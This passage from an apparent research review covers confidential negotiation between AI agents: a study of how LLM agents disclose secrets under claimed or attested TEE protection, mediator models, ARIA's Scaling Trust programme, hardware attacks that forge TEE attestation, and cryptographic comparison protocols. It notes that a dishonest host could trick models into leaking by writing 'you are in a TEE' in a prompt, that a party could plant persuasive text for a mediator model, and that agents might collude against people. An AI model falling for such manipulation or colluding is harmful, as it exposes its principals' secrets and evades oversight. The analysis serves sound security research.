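Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how models respond to such information. They had ten language models act as the seller's agent for each of ten inventions under four conditions, and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs. They gave each model a summary of the NDAI proposal, which included a warning that real TEEs are imperfect, and told it to balance progress toward a deal against the risk of leaks. The buyer's agent then asked for the full technical details, and the seller's agent replied. Another model scored the reply from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything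 revealed).

In the first condition, the prompt told the agent that it was not in a TEE and that its messages might leak. In the second, it told the agent that it was in a TEE. In the other two conditions, the agent received the same assurance but also had to call a verification tool before replying, and the tool reported either a valid or a failed attestation. The table gives the mean scores for all ten models and for five of them:

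| | Told there is no TEE | Told there is a TEE | Told there is a TEE, check passes | Told there is a TEE, check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |

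An unsupported claim of security raised the average by 0.142, and a passed check added only another 0.023. A failed check lowered the average by 0.354 compared with the claim alone, and by 0.377 compared with a passed check. Bottazzi and Park mislabel the 0.354 figure as the difference between a passed and a failed check.

The models varied widely around these averages. All ten disclosed less after a failed check than after the claim alone, but a passed check raised disclosure in seven and lowered it in three. After a passed check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each cut theirs by about 71%. GPT-5.2 disclosed a great deal in every condition, and more after a failed check than five of the ten models did after a passed one.

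Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. This may overstate the models' ability to detect danger, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o gave away more than half of the details even when the prompt plainly stated that there was no protection. A dishonest host could also exploit the models' response to an unsupported claim of protection by writing "you are in a TEE" in the prompt.

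The effect of a passed check is also hard to interpret, because the agents in that condition had both new evidence and an instruction to verify it. The instruction alone might make a model more wary. After a passed check, at least half of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed nothing. The models may have distrusted the environment, or they may have only reported the result of the check.

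The experiment used no real TEE, and the tool's answers were prewritten. Bottazzi and Park chose this setup partly to save money, but they also point out that nobody outside a real sealed negotiation could see the replies to score them. They treat disclosure as a measure of how secure the model believes its environment to be, but a model could believe the environment is secure and still hold something back in its first message, as a human negotiator might.

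A sensible design would leave this judgment to ordinary software rather than the language model. As the previous section described, such software can check the attestation before the agent's secrets enter the environment. This would reduce the harm from a gullible model, but an overcautious one would still ruin deals.

Bottazzi and Park had seen signs of that in an earlier test with Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. They expected language models to form more alliances when negotiating in a sealed environment that erased failed talks. Instead, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances, sent fewer messages and played more selfishly. The researchers suspect that the models didn't use the confidentiality because they didn't recognize it. They report this test only briefly and without figures, so it is weak evidence, but it prompted the larger experiment.

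### One model that hears both sides

The environment could contain a single mediating model instead of two agents that bargain with each other. Each side would privately tell the model what it wants and could accept, and the model would announce whether a deal was possible. A simple program can compare reserve prices, but it can't weigh a condition such as "we could accept a later delivery if you drop the penalty clause, unless the delay affects our largest customer".

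*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable model could serve as the trusted third party that cryptographers usually treat as hypothetical. The model would have to keep no memory between sessions, and the system around it would restrict its inputs and outputs. All parties would also have to agree that the model was competent at the task and would treat them as they expected.

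*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that runs such models inside TEEs and can serve several parties at once. A TEE doesn't stop the model from repeating one party's secrets in an answer that the other party is allowed to read. The design therefore adapts latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training so that it learns not to quote confidential input word for word, even under pressure. A paraphrase could reveal just as much, and unlike a fixed one-bit output, this training doesn't guarantee a limit on how much can leak.

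Attestation can't show that a mediator model is fair, or that neither party has slipped in a sentence that persuades it to favor them. Both parties depend on the mediator's judgment without seeing how it reached its decision, and neither has an agent representing it, as each would if two opposing agents bargained. Restricting the mediator's output to "deal" or "no deal" limits what it can leak, but also prevents it from explaining a compromise that neither side had thought of, which is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

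### ARIA's program

The largest effort to test such ideas comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. It funded Bottazzi and Park's work, and its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets out a £49.8 million program to build tools for agents that must deal with others they don't trust.

ARIA's program thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), gives "verifiable forgetting" as an example of a contract that agents could make but people can't. A borrower could show a lender's agent her financial history and get proof that the agent had deleted it after the loan decision. ARIA considers secure hardware already practical, but with weaker guarantees than cryptography that computes on hidden data, which is still too slow for many uses. It therefore suggests secure hardware for low-stakes interactions, and cryptography for high-stakes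 ones where the computation is light or the parties can accept the overhead.

ARIA also funded short preliminary projects. In one of them, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro and colleagues studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design rules for their dealings, negotiate over them and then follow them.

The central experiment will be an "Arena" in Britain where agents run small businesses that trade with one another, make payments and operate machines. ARIA plans to score agents on how well they complete their tasks and how well they keep to their security rules, such as not leaking data. Other teams will earn rewards for making the agents break those rules. The first prize fund is £8 million. ARIA planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027, so it has produced no results yet.

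ARIA told applicants that Scaling Trust "is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals that emphasised safety too much would be at a disadvantage. But the programme's thesis lists the danger that agents that know how to use cryptography might collude against people, which is similar to the danger Duclaux and colleagues saw in transparent programs.

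## What must be trusted for a sealed environment to stay sealed?

An agent that sends its code to a trusted execution environment (TEE) must trust a chip it can't inspect, the company that made the chip, and whoever houses the machine. Asad and colleagues point out that AMD's design concentrates most of the necessary trust in AMD rather than removing the need for it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke the protections of both AMD and Intel processors.

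### Two ways for the seal to fail

Suppose A and B have sent their programs to a TEE that B hosts. If B finds a way to read the TEE's memory, it learns A's code, including A's capitulation threshold. A cannot notice, because the agreed program is still running on a genuine chip and the attestation report is therefore true. But B has to attack the particular machine that holds A's program.

If B has copied a chip's signing key, it can forge an attestation report for a TEE that doesn't exist. A checks the signature, the random number and the measurement, finds nothing wrong, and sends its code to an ordinary computer, where B can read it and make up the verdict. B can use the same key against any number of victims until the manufacturer revokes the key's certificate or the victims stop accepting that chip.

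*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel processors hold the attestation key in main memory, so an attacker who can read that memory may be able to forge attestations. AMD keeps its attestation key inside the security processor. On both, however, the environment's own key for signing verdicts is in the virtual machine's memory, and an attacker who can read that memory can forge that environment's verdicts.

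### The links in the chain

The seal depends on seven assumptions:

| Link | What the agents assume | What happens if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The circuits isolate and encrypt memory as described, with no backdoor | The host may read or change the agents' programs |
| Manufacturer's root key | Only the manufacturer can certify a chip | Whoever has the key can invent TEEs that pass every check |
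| Firmware | The chip's built-in software has no exploitable flaw | The host may read memory, forge attestation, or both |
| Physical custody | Whoever holds the machine doesn't tamper with it | The host may read memory and, on some chips, forge attestation |
| Code inside | The environment and validators do only what the agents agreed | Secrets leave through the output, or the verdict is wrong |
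| Build | The compiler faithfully translates the source code that the agents read | The measurement matches a program that neither agent has really examined |
| Deletion | No readable copy survives the session | The host recovers the programs later |

Flaws in firmware are common enough that agents should expect them. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) describes a Google review of TDX, Intel's technology for sealing a whole virtual machine. The reviewers found 81 possible routes of attack and confirmed 10 security flaws.

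The code inside is at risk from the agents as well as the host. A's program is an input to the environment, and if the software that reads it has a bug, A could write a program that exploits the bug to take control. A could then read B's program, which is in the same virtual machine. Attestation wouldn't reveal the takeover, because the chip measured the software at launch, before the takeover happened.

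Both agents might also build the environment with the same compromised compiler. Their measurements would then match, and neither agent would detect the backdoor the compiler inserted. Sometimes they can't build all of the environment. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which adds its own software layer between the hypervisor and the customer's virtual machine. Until Microsoft released an open-source version, outsiders couldn't rebuild that layer to calculate its expected measurement.

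Deletion protects a secret only if everything else that must be trusted has worked. If the host has already copied the secret, erasing the original leaves the copy, and a fake TEE never has to erase anything. Hardware can also fail to clear itself. AMD (2026) disclosed in a February bulletin that its SEV firmware did not fully flush the unit that controls which parts of memory attached devices can reach. The flaw shows that reading the environment's source code isn't enough to confirm that everything has been erased, though it doesn't mean a host could recover an erased program.

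### Three attacks that need access to the machine

In 2025, university researchers published three attacks that require someone to attach a small device to a server's memory:

| Attack | Products | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon processors | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon processors; AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
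| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

The Intel generations come from Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, and the TEE.fail attack extended the threat to the newer DDR5.

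SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap researchers built their device from second-hand electronics. They extracted the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM's device is much cheaper. It is also more powerful, because it can change protected memory as well as observe it. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says their attack leaves no trace.

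TEE.fail is the most serious of the three attacks for anyone relying on current hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date, so a remote agent that insisted on the latest firmware would still have accepted their forged attestations. Earlier researchers had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

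The stolen Intel key also undermined protection for graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large neural networks. NVIDIA's GPUs produce their own attestation, but Chuang and colleagues could present an attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language-model application that passed NVIDIA's check without any TEE protection. They didn't need to extract a secret from the GPU, because nothing reliable tied its attestation to the machine that presented it. An agent whose weights run on a GPU therefore needs evidence that the processor and the GPU belong to the same sealed machine.

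Neither manufacturer accepted that these attacks broke its promises. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and that it wouldn't issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It added that an optional integrity feature on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the threat model and that it plans no mitigations.

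AMD hasn't applied this rule consistently. In December 2025 it released fixes for another physical attack, which could have let an attacker run code on its security processor, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside the threat model. It had earlier responded to BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. The firmware now checks for this kind of tampering when the machine starts, and Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report shows whether the check was completed.

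The weakness behind the 2025 attacks is that server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An update can't fix it. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers didn't have the weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. They say Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte, which an agent built on a large neural network may need.

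### Forging attestation without opening the machine

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't compromise newer firmware. Each chip contains a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly to derive a signing key, applying the hash fewer times for newer firmware. Firmware version 10, for example, receives a value hashed one time fewer than version 9's. Anyone with version 10's value can hash it once to get version 9's, but no one can feasibly reverse the hash, so an attacker who breaks version 9 can't sign as version 10.

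The root seed, however, yields the keys for every version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract it from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which a server's operator can normally do through its remote management system. Researchers had extracted such seeds in 2021, but only with physical access.

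A host that has the seed can forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't written yet. The remote agent's usual precaution of refusing outdated firmware doesn't help, because the forged signature is what an up-to-date chip would produce.

Shen and Qin told AMD about the first half of the attack in January 2026 and agreed to keep it secret until May 12. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes that half as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says it doesn't work on firmware released since. AMD replied that the second half, which extracts the seed, required no action because it depends on the first.

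This reply would reassure a server owner who updates the firmware and wants to keep intruders out, but it doesn't help an agent whose opponent owns the server. The opponent can install the old firmware, extract the seed once, and then forge reports that list the new firmware. An agent should therefore refuse Milan processors unless it has other reasons to trust whoever has controlled them. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan and don't claim that it works on later generations.

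Another attack from 2026, Fabricked, also works without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that it lets a malicious host read and write a SEV-SNP virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports, and succeeded every time. AMD usually responds to firmware flaws with an update that raises the version number in the attestation report, but on Milan, a host with the root seed could forge the new number too.

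Intel's chips also leak information to software on the host. According to AMD's *TDXRay*, a toolset of the same name can trace which parts of its memory a TDX virtual machine uses, without decrypting them. AMD considers such leaks known and out of scope for its own chips, and advises programmers to write code whose memory accesses and timing don't depend on secrets. It would be hard to write a validator for arbitrary programs this way, because what the validator does depends on the secret program it reads.

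### When the host is the other agent

The manufacturers' position on physical attacks makes sense for a rented cloud, where customers mostly worry about malicious software on the host. The provider has guards, a reputation to protect and thousands of other customers. Two agents that meet online may have no such provider between them. If A sends its code to a server in B's office, B has physical access, control of the operating system, plenty of time and a strong interest in A's secrets. B also has no cloud business to lose, so the limit Stephenson and colleagues calculated for the value of a secret doesn't apply.

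Some blockchain networks already let strangers host the TEEs. Chuang and colleagues point out that a machine anywhere can often join by presenting a valid attestation. One system they attacked, BuilderNet, assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars in value each month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without detection. In another network, Secret, every node that processes private contracts holds the same master key. The researchers obtained this key by attacking a single node, which exposed the whole network's private data.

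If many TEEs share one master key, compromising the weakest host does as much damage as compromising all the others. The exchange between A and B limits this damage by creating a new key for each session. But if A's source code leaks, A can't replace it as easily as it could replace a key.

### Neutral hosts and proof of location

If a cloud provider with no stake in either agent hosts the TEE, the agents no longer need to trust each other with the machine, but both must trust the provider, its employees and any government that can give it orders. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and large-scale state surveillance as ways an attacker might reach a server in a data center.

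A remote agent also needs to know that the machine really is there. Ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software but not the building, so B could claim to be renting a cloud server while running the TEE at home. Rezabek and colleagues address this with a design that produces a "proof of cloud". It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software a machine has loaded and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key, and the remote agent checks three things:

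1. The manufacturer's certificates show that a genuine TEE produced the attestation report.
2. The provider's certificate shows that the TPM's record came from one of the provider's machines.
3. Matching values in the report and the record show that both came from the same machine.

Without the last check, B could run the TEE at home and attach a genuine TPM record from a rented cloud server.

The prototype uses Intel's TDX on Google Cloud. The design doesn't yet work with AMD processors, because AMD's SEV-SNP measures the software only at launch and lacks the registers that TDX uses to record what loads later.

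An agent using this design no longer has to trust B about where the machine is, but it does have to trust the provider's physical security, the provider's certificates and the TPM. Many cloud servers offer only a TPM simulated in software, which is generally no more secure than the hypervisor that runs it. Rezabek and colleagues therefore describe a second version, for customers who rent a whole physical machine, that lets the agent verify the hypervisor too. If the link between the TPM and the TEE fails, the agent still has ordinary attestation, so it is no worse off than without the extra check.

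In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several independent organizations maintain a public register of chips and their verified locations. According to Sakurai, the evidence for an entry can include members' visits to the machine, and a majority must vote to add it. The agents no longer depend on the word of a single provider, but they must trust that most members are honest and that nobody moves a machine after its inspection.

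### Endorsement by an organization

Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses neither the TPM nor the shared register. An organization reads each chip's unique ID from evidence signed by the manufacturer, then signs a certificate for that ID with its own key. A remote agent performs ordinary attestation, extracts the chip's ID and checks that the organization has certified it. The organization can revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer.

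This would stop B from using an attestation key it had stolen from its own server. The manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to B's chip, which the organization has never certified. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds reported by Rezabek and colleagues for obtaining a signed TPM record. TEE Anchor also covers AMD's SEV-SNP and a design by Arm, although Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator.

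The agent has to trust the organization to guard its machines, its signing key and its supply chain. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organization's machines, including those who tampered with a machine before delivery, and suggests that organizations reset any secrets an earlier owner could have copied. A Milan root seed can't be reset because it is burned into the chip. The certificate proves only that the organization once registered the machine and hasn't withdrawn its endorsement, so it doesn't establish where the machine is.

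For two agents, which organization endorses the server matters more than the certificate itself. If B's own company endorses the server, the certificate proves that B controls it, which is the risk A wants to avoid. The two agents need to agree on an organization that is independent of both.

Intel and AMD offer similar schemes, each of which works only with the manufacturer's own chips. Intel lets the owner of a machine sign a statement of ownership, while AMD gives registered cloud providers an attestation key that identifies the provider. Shen and Qin note that AMD delivers the provider's key to the machine under the protection of the chip's own key, so the provider's key is no more secure than the chip's.

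### Two manufacturers instead of one

An agent that doesn't want to depend on a single manufacturer can use TEEs from two, which makes a false verdict less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose A and B run the same validators in an Intel TEE and an AMD TEE and accept a verdict only if both agree. If each TEE has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that both give a false verdict is at most 0.25%. But each TEE holds a complete copy of both programs, so the chance that at least one leaks is 9.75%, almost double the risk with one TEE.

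Splitting the programs into shares, as Stephenson and colleagues proposed for inventions, would protect them in storage if each manufacturer's TEE held one share. If one TEE then combines the shares so that a validator can examine a program, a flaw in that TEE could again expose the program. The TEEs could instead compute on the shares without combining them, but that requires the cryptographic protocols of the other family of designs.

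Failures are also unlikely to be independent. TEE.fail affects both Intel and AMD because both use deterministic encryption, and a host that holds both machines could attack both. Splitting across manufacturers removes the need to trust any one of them only if different organizations hold the machines, and the agents must then trust those organizations not to conspire.

### Less code to trust

Better hosting does not protect against bugs in the environment's own software. A program that verifies other programs is usually large, and a bug in it can produce a wrong result. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reduces the amount of code that must be correct by moving the difficult work outside the TEE. Untrusted software analyzes a program and produces claims about what is true after each instruction. A small checker inside the TEE tests these claims against the instructions and generates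 logical formulas that must hold if the program obeys the chosen policy.

Proving the formulas normally requires a solver, which is a complicated program with bugs. Agora offers rewards to outsiders who look for a case in which a formula fails. If someone finds one, the system marks the program as insecure. If enough people search without success, it records the program as verified on a blockchain, where anyone can audit the result. For a policy that confines a program to its own region of memory, Agora required users to trust 72% less policy-specific code than an existing verifier did.

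Agora's users must trust the TEE, the blockchain and that enough honest and skilled bug hunters take part, but they no longer have to trust the analyzer, the solver or a company that runs the service. A search that finds no bugs is weaker evidence than a proof. Chen and colleagues don't consider side channels, so Agora doesn't address the kind of leak that TDXRay measures.

Agora would also be a poor choice for examining A's secret program, because outsiders receive formulas derived from the program and could learn about it from them. Agora could help to check the environment and its validators, though, since that software is public and both agents must be able to read it anyway.

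Researchers can also use mathematical proof to check the TEE's design. Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, built a formal model of SEV from its specification and checked that the model protects a virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity. This can expose mistakes in the design, but a real chip may differ from the model. AMD publishes no description of how it protects the root seed, so a model based on public specifications couldn't have revealed the flaw that Shen and Qin found.

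## How can secret values or programs be compared with no trusted machine?

Two agents can compute the result together without a sealed machine by exchanging messages that hide their inputs. Each has to trust only its own computer and software, and the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the first problem of this kind in 1982, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing how much money they have.

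### Which number is larger?

Yao's first solution took time and memory that grew exponentially with the length of the numbers. In 2005, Hsiao-Ying Lin and Wen-Guey Tzeng published a much faster method, which asks whether two lists have an entry in common. Suppose A has 6 and B has 4, which are 110 and 100 in binary:

1. For every 1 in its number, A writes down the digits up to and including that 1. This gives {1, 11}.
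2. For every 0 in its number, B writes down the digits up to and including that 0, but changes the 0 to a 1. This gives {11, 101}.
3. If the lists share an entry, A's number is larger. Here both contain 11.

The method works because two different numbers of the same length have the same digits from the left until a position where the larger has a 1 and the smaller has a 0. If A's number is larger, both lists contain the shared digits followed by a 1. If A's number is smaller or equal, no entries match. For example, if the numbers were swapped, A's list would be {1} and B's would be {111}.

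The agents can compare the lists privately with a variant of the Diffie-Hellman exchange. They hash each entry to a number h, and each agent has a secret exponent, a for A and b for B. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes it infeasible to recover an exponent. A sends hᵃ for each of its entries, and B raises these to the power b and returns them in random order. B also sends hᵇ for each of its own entries in random order, and A raises those to the power a. Since (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, equal entries give equal results, and the other results look random.

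Without the shuffling, A would learn which entry matched, and therefore where the two numbers first differ. The agents also pad their lists with random entries, because the length of A's list would otherwise reveal how many 1s its number contains.

*A Method for Securely Comparing Integers using Binary Trees* (Tueno, Janneck and Boehm, 2023) describes a protocol in which B does most of the computation. Suppose B has 3 and wants to know whether A's number is at least as large. The three-digit binary numbers that qualify are 011 and everything that begins with 1, so B checks A's number against those two patterns. A encrypts each digit separately with a scheme that lets B add encrypted numbers, so B can count the mismatches with each pattern without seeing the digits. If A has 4 (100), the second pattern has no mismatches, so the answer is yes. If A has 2 (010), each pattern has one mismatch,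 so the answer is no. B must disguise the counts before A decrypts them, or they would reveal something about B's number.

B can also combine the encrypted answer with a random bit that B chooses. A then learns nothing from the bit it decrypts until B reveals the random bit. This is useful when the comparison is one step in a longer computation. Tueno and colleagues assume semi-honest parties.

A buyer and seller can make a deal if the buyer's limit is at least the seller's reserve price. The list method tests whether one number is strictly larger than another, so the buyer enters its limit plus one. If the buyer's limit is £110 and the seller's reserve price is £100, comparing the lists shows that 111 is larger than 100, and both sides learn that they can make a deal.

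The buyer and seller still need a price. If the protocol output the midpoint of their limits, £105, the buyer, whose limit is £110, could calculate the seller's as 2 × 105 − 110 = 100. Instead, they could name a price openly, such as £104, and privately test whether both would accept it. An agent that would refuse £104 learns nothing about the other's answer, because the result is "no" either way.

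### Are two secrets the same?

In a variant called the socialist millionaires' problem, the two want to know only whether they are equally rich. Exchanging hashes to find out can reveal a secret that is easy to guess. Suppose both agents run the same published program and differ only in their capitulation thresholds. If A sends a hash of its code, B can find A's threshold by hashing the program with each threshold from 1 to 1,000,000 until one matches.

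Adding a random number before hashing, as in a commitment, would stop B from guessing only if B didn't know the number. The agents would then have to use different numbers, so identical programs would give different digests.

A private equality test avoids this problem. Let A's secret be x and B's be y, and let h be a public number. The arithmetic again uses remainders, so that nobody can recover an exponent:

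1. A chooses secret exponents a and c, and B chooses b and d. Through two Diffie-Hellman exchanges, they create the shared numbers g = hᵃᵇ and k = hᶜᵈ.
2. A chooses a random r and sends P₁ = kʳ and Q₁ = hʳgˣ. B chooses a random s and sends P₂ = kˢ and Q₂ = hˢgʸ.
3. They raise Q₁/Q₂ to the power cd together, with A applying c and B applying d.
4. They check whether the result equals P₁/P₂.

The result of step 3 is kʳ⁻ˢ × gᶜᵈ⁽ˣ⁻ʸ⁾, and P₁/P₂ is kʳ⁻ˢ. The two values are equal only if x = y. Otherwise the extra factor looks random, because neither agent knows both c and d. In the full protocol, every message includes a zero-knowledge proof that the sender followed the steps. A dishonest agent can therefore test only one guess per run, and only while the other takes part. The messaging software Off-the-Record uses this protocol to let two people confirm they share a secret.

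Two agents could use the test to follow Tennenholtz's rule of cooperating only with an identical program. Each enters a digest of its code and cooperates if the answer is yes. In that case, each also learns the other's entire code, including its threshold, because it is the same as its own. If the answer is no, they learn only that their programs differ.

Like the rule it is based on, the test can fail two programs that always act alike, because changing one comment changes the digest. The agents could strip out comments and standardize the layout first, but the digests would still differ if one program were written as "accept if the offer is at least 100" and the other as "refuse if the offer is below 100". No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. To recognize even some equivalent pairs like this one, the agents have to analyze what the programs do,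 which requires a way to run any agreed computation on secret inputs.

### One gate of a garbled circuit

Yao's later method, the garbled circuit, can do this for any computation the agents can write as a circuit of simple logical operations, called gates. It relies on oblivious transfer, in which A offers two strings and B takes one. A doesn't learn which one B took, and B learns nothing about the other.

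Suppose A has two strings, and B should be able to read only one without A learning which. One way to do this is for B to send A two public keys while knowing the private key for only one. A encrypts the first string with the first key and the second with the other. B can decrypt only one of them, and A can't tell which because the keys look alike. To prevent B from knowing both private keys, A can fix a number beforehand and require the product of the two public keys to equal it.

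The test of a £104 price needs a single AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Let A be the buyer and B the seller, with 1 meaning "accept". For each of the gate's two inputs and its output, A invents two random labels, one that stands for 0 and one that stands for 1. Real labels are usually 128 bits long, but four digits are enough to show the idea:

| Buyer | Seller | Output | Label that A encrypts | Labels needed to decrypt it |
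|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1196 | 5831 and 9414 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1196 | 5831 and 7350 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1196 | 2067 and 9414 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8842 | 2067 and 7350 |

A sends B only the four ciphertexts, in random order. If A accepts the price, it also sends the label 2067, which looks to B like any other random number. B needs the label for its own answer, but asking A for it directly would reveal that answer, so B uses oblivious transfer to choose between 9414 and 7350.

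If B accepts, it holds 2067 and 7350, which decrypt one row to give 8842. B knows which row to try from a spare bit attached to each label. A then reveals that 8842 means 1, so both know they have a deal. If B refuses, it gets 1196 whatever A's answer was, so it learns nothing about that answer.

In a larger circuit, A reveals the meaning of only the final labels. B uses the output label of one gate to open the next, without knowing whether it stands for 0 or 1. Comparing two 32-bit prices takes 32 AND gates. The circuit also contains XOR gates, which output 1 if exactly one input is 1, but a later improvement lets B evaluate them without ciphertexts. Other improvements reduced the ciphertexts for each AND gate from four to two, so the garbled comparison takes about one kilobyte.

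Complicated programs take far more computation. An ordinary program follows one branch and skips the other, but a circuit has to compute both, because the choice of branch could reveal a secret. Loops must run for their maximum length for the same reason. A must also garble the circuit again for every run, because B could open extra rows if it ever held both labels for the same input.

### When the other agent cheats

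Yao's protocol protects only against semi-honest parties. B can stop early, but it can't invent a valid output label it hasn't computed. A can do more harm, because B can't see what the garbled circuit does. A could send a circuit that outputs the first digit of B's limit instead of the agreed answer. A could also spoil the ciphertexts that B needs when that digit is 1, and learn that the digit is 1 if B reports an error.

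To guard against tampering, A can garble the circuit 100 times. B picks 99 of the copies at random, A reveals all their labels, and B checks that they compute the agreed function. B then uses the remaining copy. If A has tampered with one copy, B will miss it only 1% of the time. More complex versions leave several copies unopened, run them all, and take the majority result, which makes successful cheating much less likely.

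In another approach, from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in the 1980s, the sender of every message must include a zero-knowledge proof that it has followed the protocol. Newer methods build checks into the garbled gates. All these methods force the agents to compute the agreed function, but, like the perfect third party, they can't guarantee that the inputs are truthful.

### Comparing stockpiles of exploits

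Governments have a similar problem with software exploits, which use a flaw in a program to break into computers. A state that keeps a flaw secret also leaves its own systems exposed to it, and the flaw is worth less to the state if a rival has found it too. States might therefore agree to disclose the flaws that more than one of them knows about, if they could identify those flaws without revealing the rest.

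Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) designed EXTRUST, a system for comparing states' secret values without a trusted machine. They rejected trusted execution environments (TEEs) because each state would have to trust the countries that make the processors not to add backdoors.

Their first prototype stored hashes of the flaws on a shared blockchain. Each flaw's identifier combined the affected product, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function. The researchers estimate about 2⁸¹ possible identifiers, but the product and the type of weakness account for only 2²⁸ combinations, or about 268 million. A state that could list a product's function names could hash every likely identifier and check the results against its own copy of the blockchain without the other states noticing.

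The main design uses secure computation among all the states instead. Every state enters the same number of flaw identifiers, padding its list with random ones to hide the size of its stockpile. It enters two random keys with each identifier. The circuit merges the sorted lists and compares neighboring entries. For each identifier, it releases one key if only one state holds the flaw, and the other key if another state holds it too. All the states see the shuffled keys, but only the state that entered a key knows which flaw it refers to.

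The design protects an honest state even if all the others are malicious and work together. Reinhold and colleagues estimated its speed by timing a random circuit with as many AND gates as the comparison would need. With up to 500 flaws per state, a comparison would take about 4 minutes for two states and 31 minutes for five, which the researchers consider acceptable for a process that might run daily or weekly. For 15 states with up to 1,000 flaws each, the estimate rises to just over eight hours. They say the design won't scale to many states unless a few independent servers do the computing.

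Two states may describe the same flaw differently and miss the match, which is another form of the changed-comment problem. More detailed identifiers make this more likely, but less detailed ones may make different flaws appear to match. The researchers prefer to miss some matches because they think states would lose confidence in a system that often reported false ones.

### Hiding the test as well

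Both agents know the function F in all these protocols, but B may also want to hide the test it applies to A, especially if its validator is a copy of B itself. Private function evaluation hides the test by treating the secret function as data. A universal circuit takes a description of another circuit and an input for it, and outputs what the described circuit would have produced. The universal circuit is public, so the agents can garble it in the usual way. B enters its validator, A enters its source code, and the circuit outputs the verdict.

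Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 that a universal circuit for functions of n gates needs a number of gates proportional to n log n. Hiding the test therefore multiplies the work by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the test. B can hide part of the test with less computation by garbling it directly. The four ciphertexts of an AND gate look just like those of an OR gate, so A would see how the gates are connected but not what each one does.

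However, A would not know what question it was answering. B could instead use the verdict to learn about the point at which A would give in, as it could with a secret validator in a sealed environment.

### Analyzing two secret formulas

A validator for programs has to do more than compare numbers. A standard technique turns a question about a program into a formula whose variables are each true or false. A SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true, or shows that none exist.

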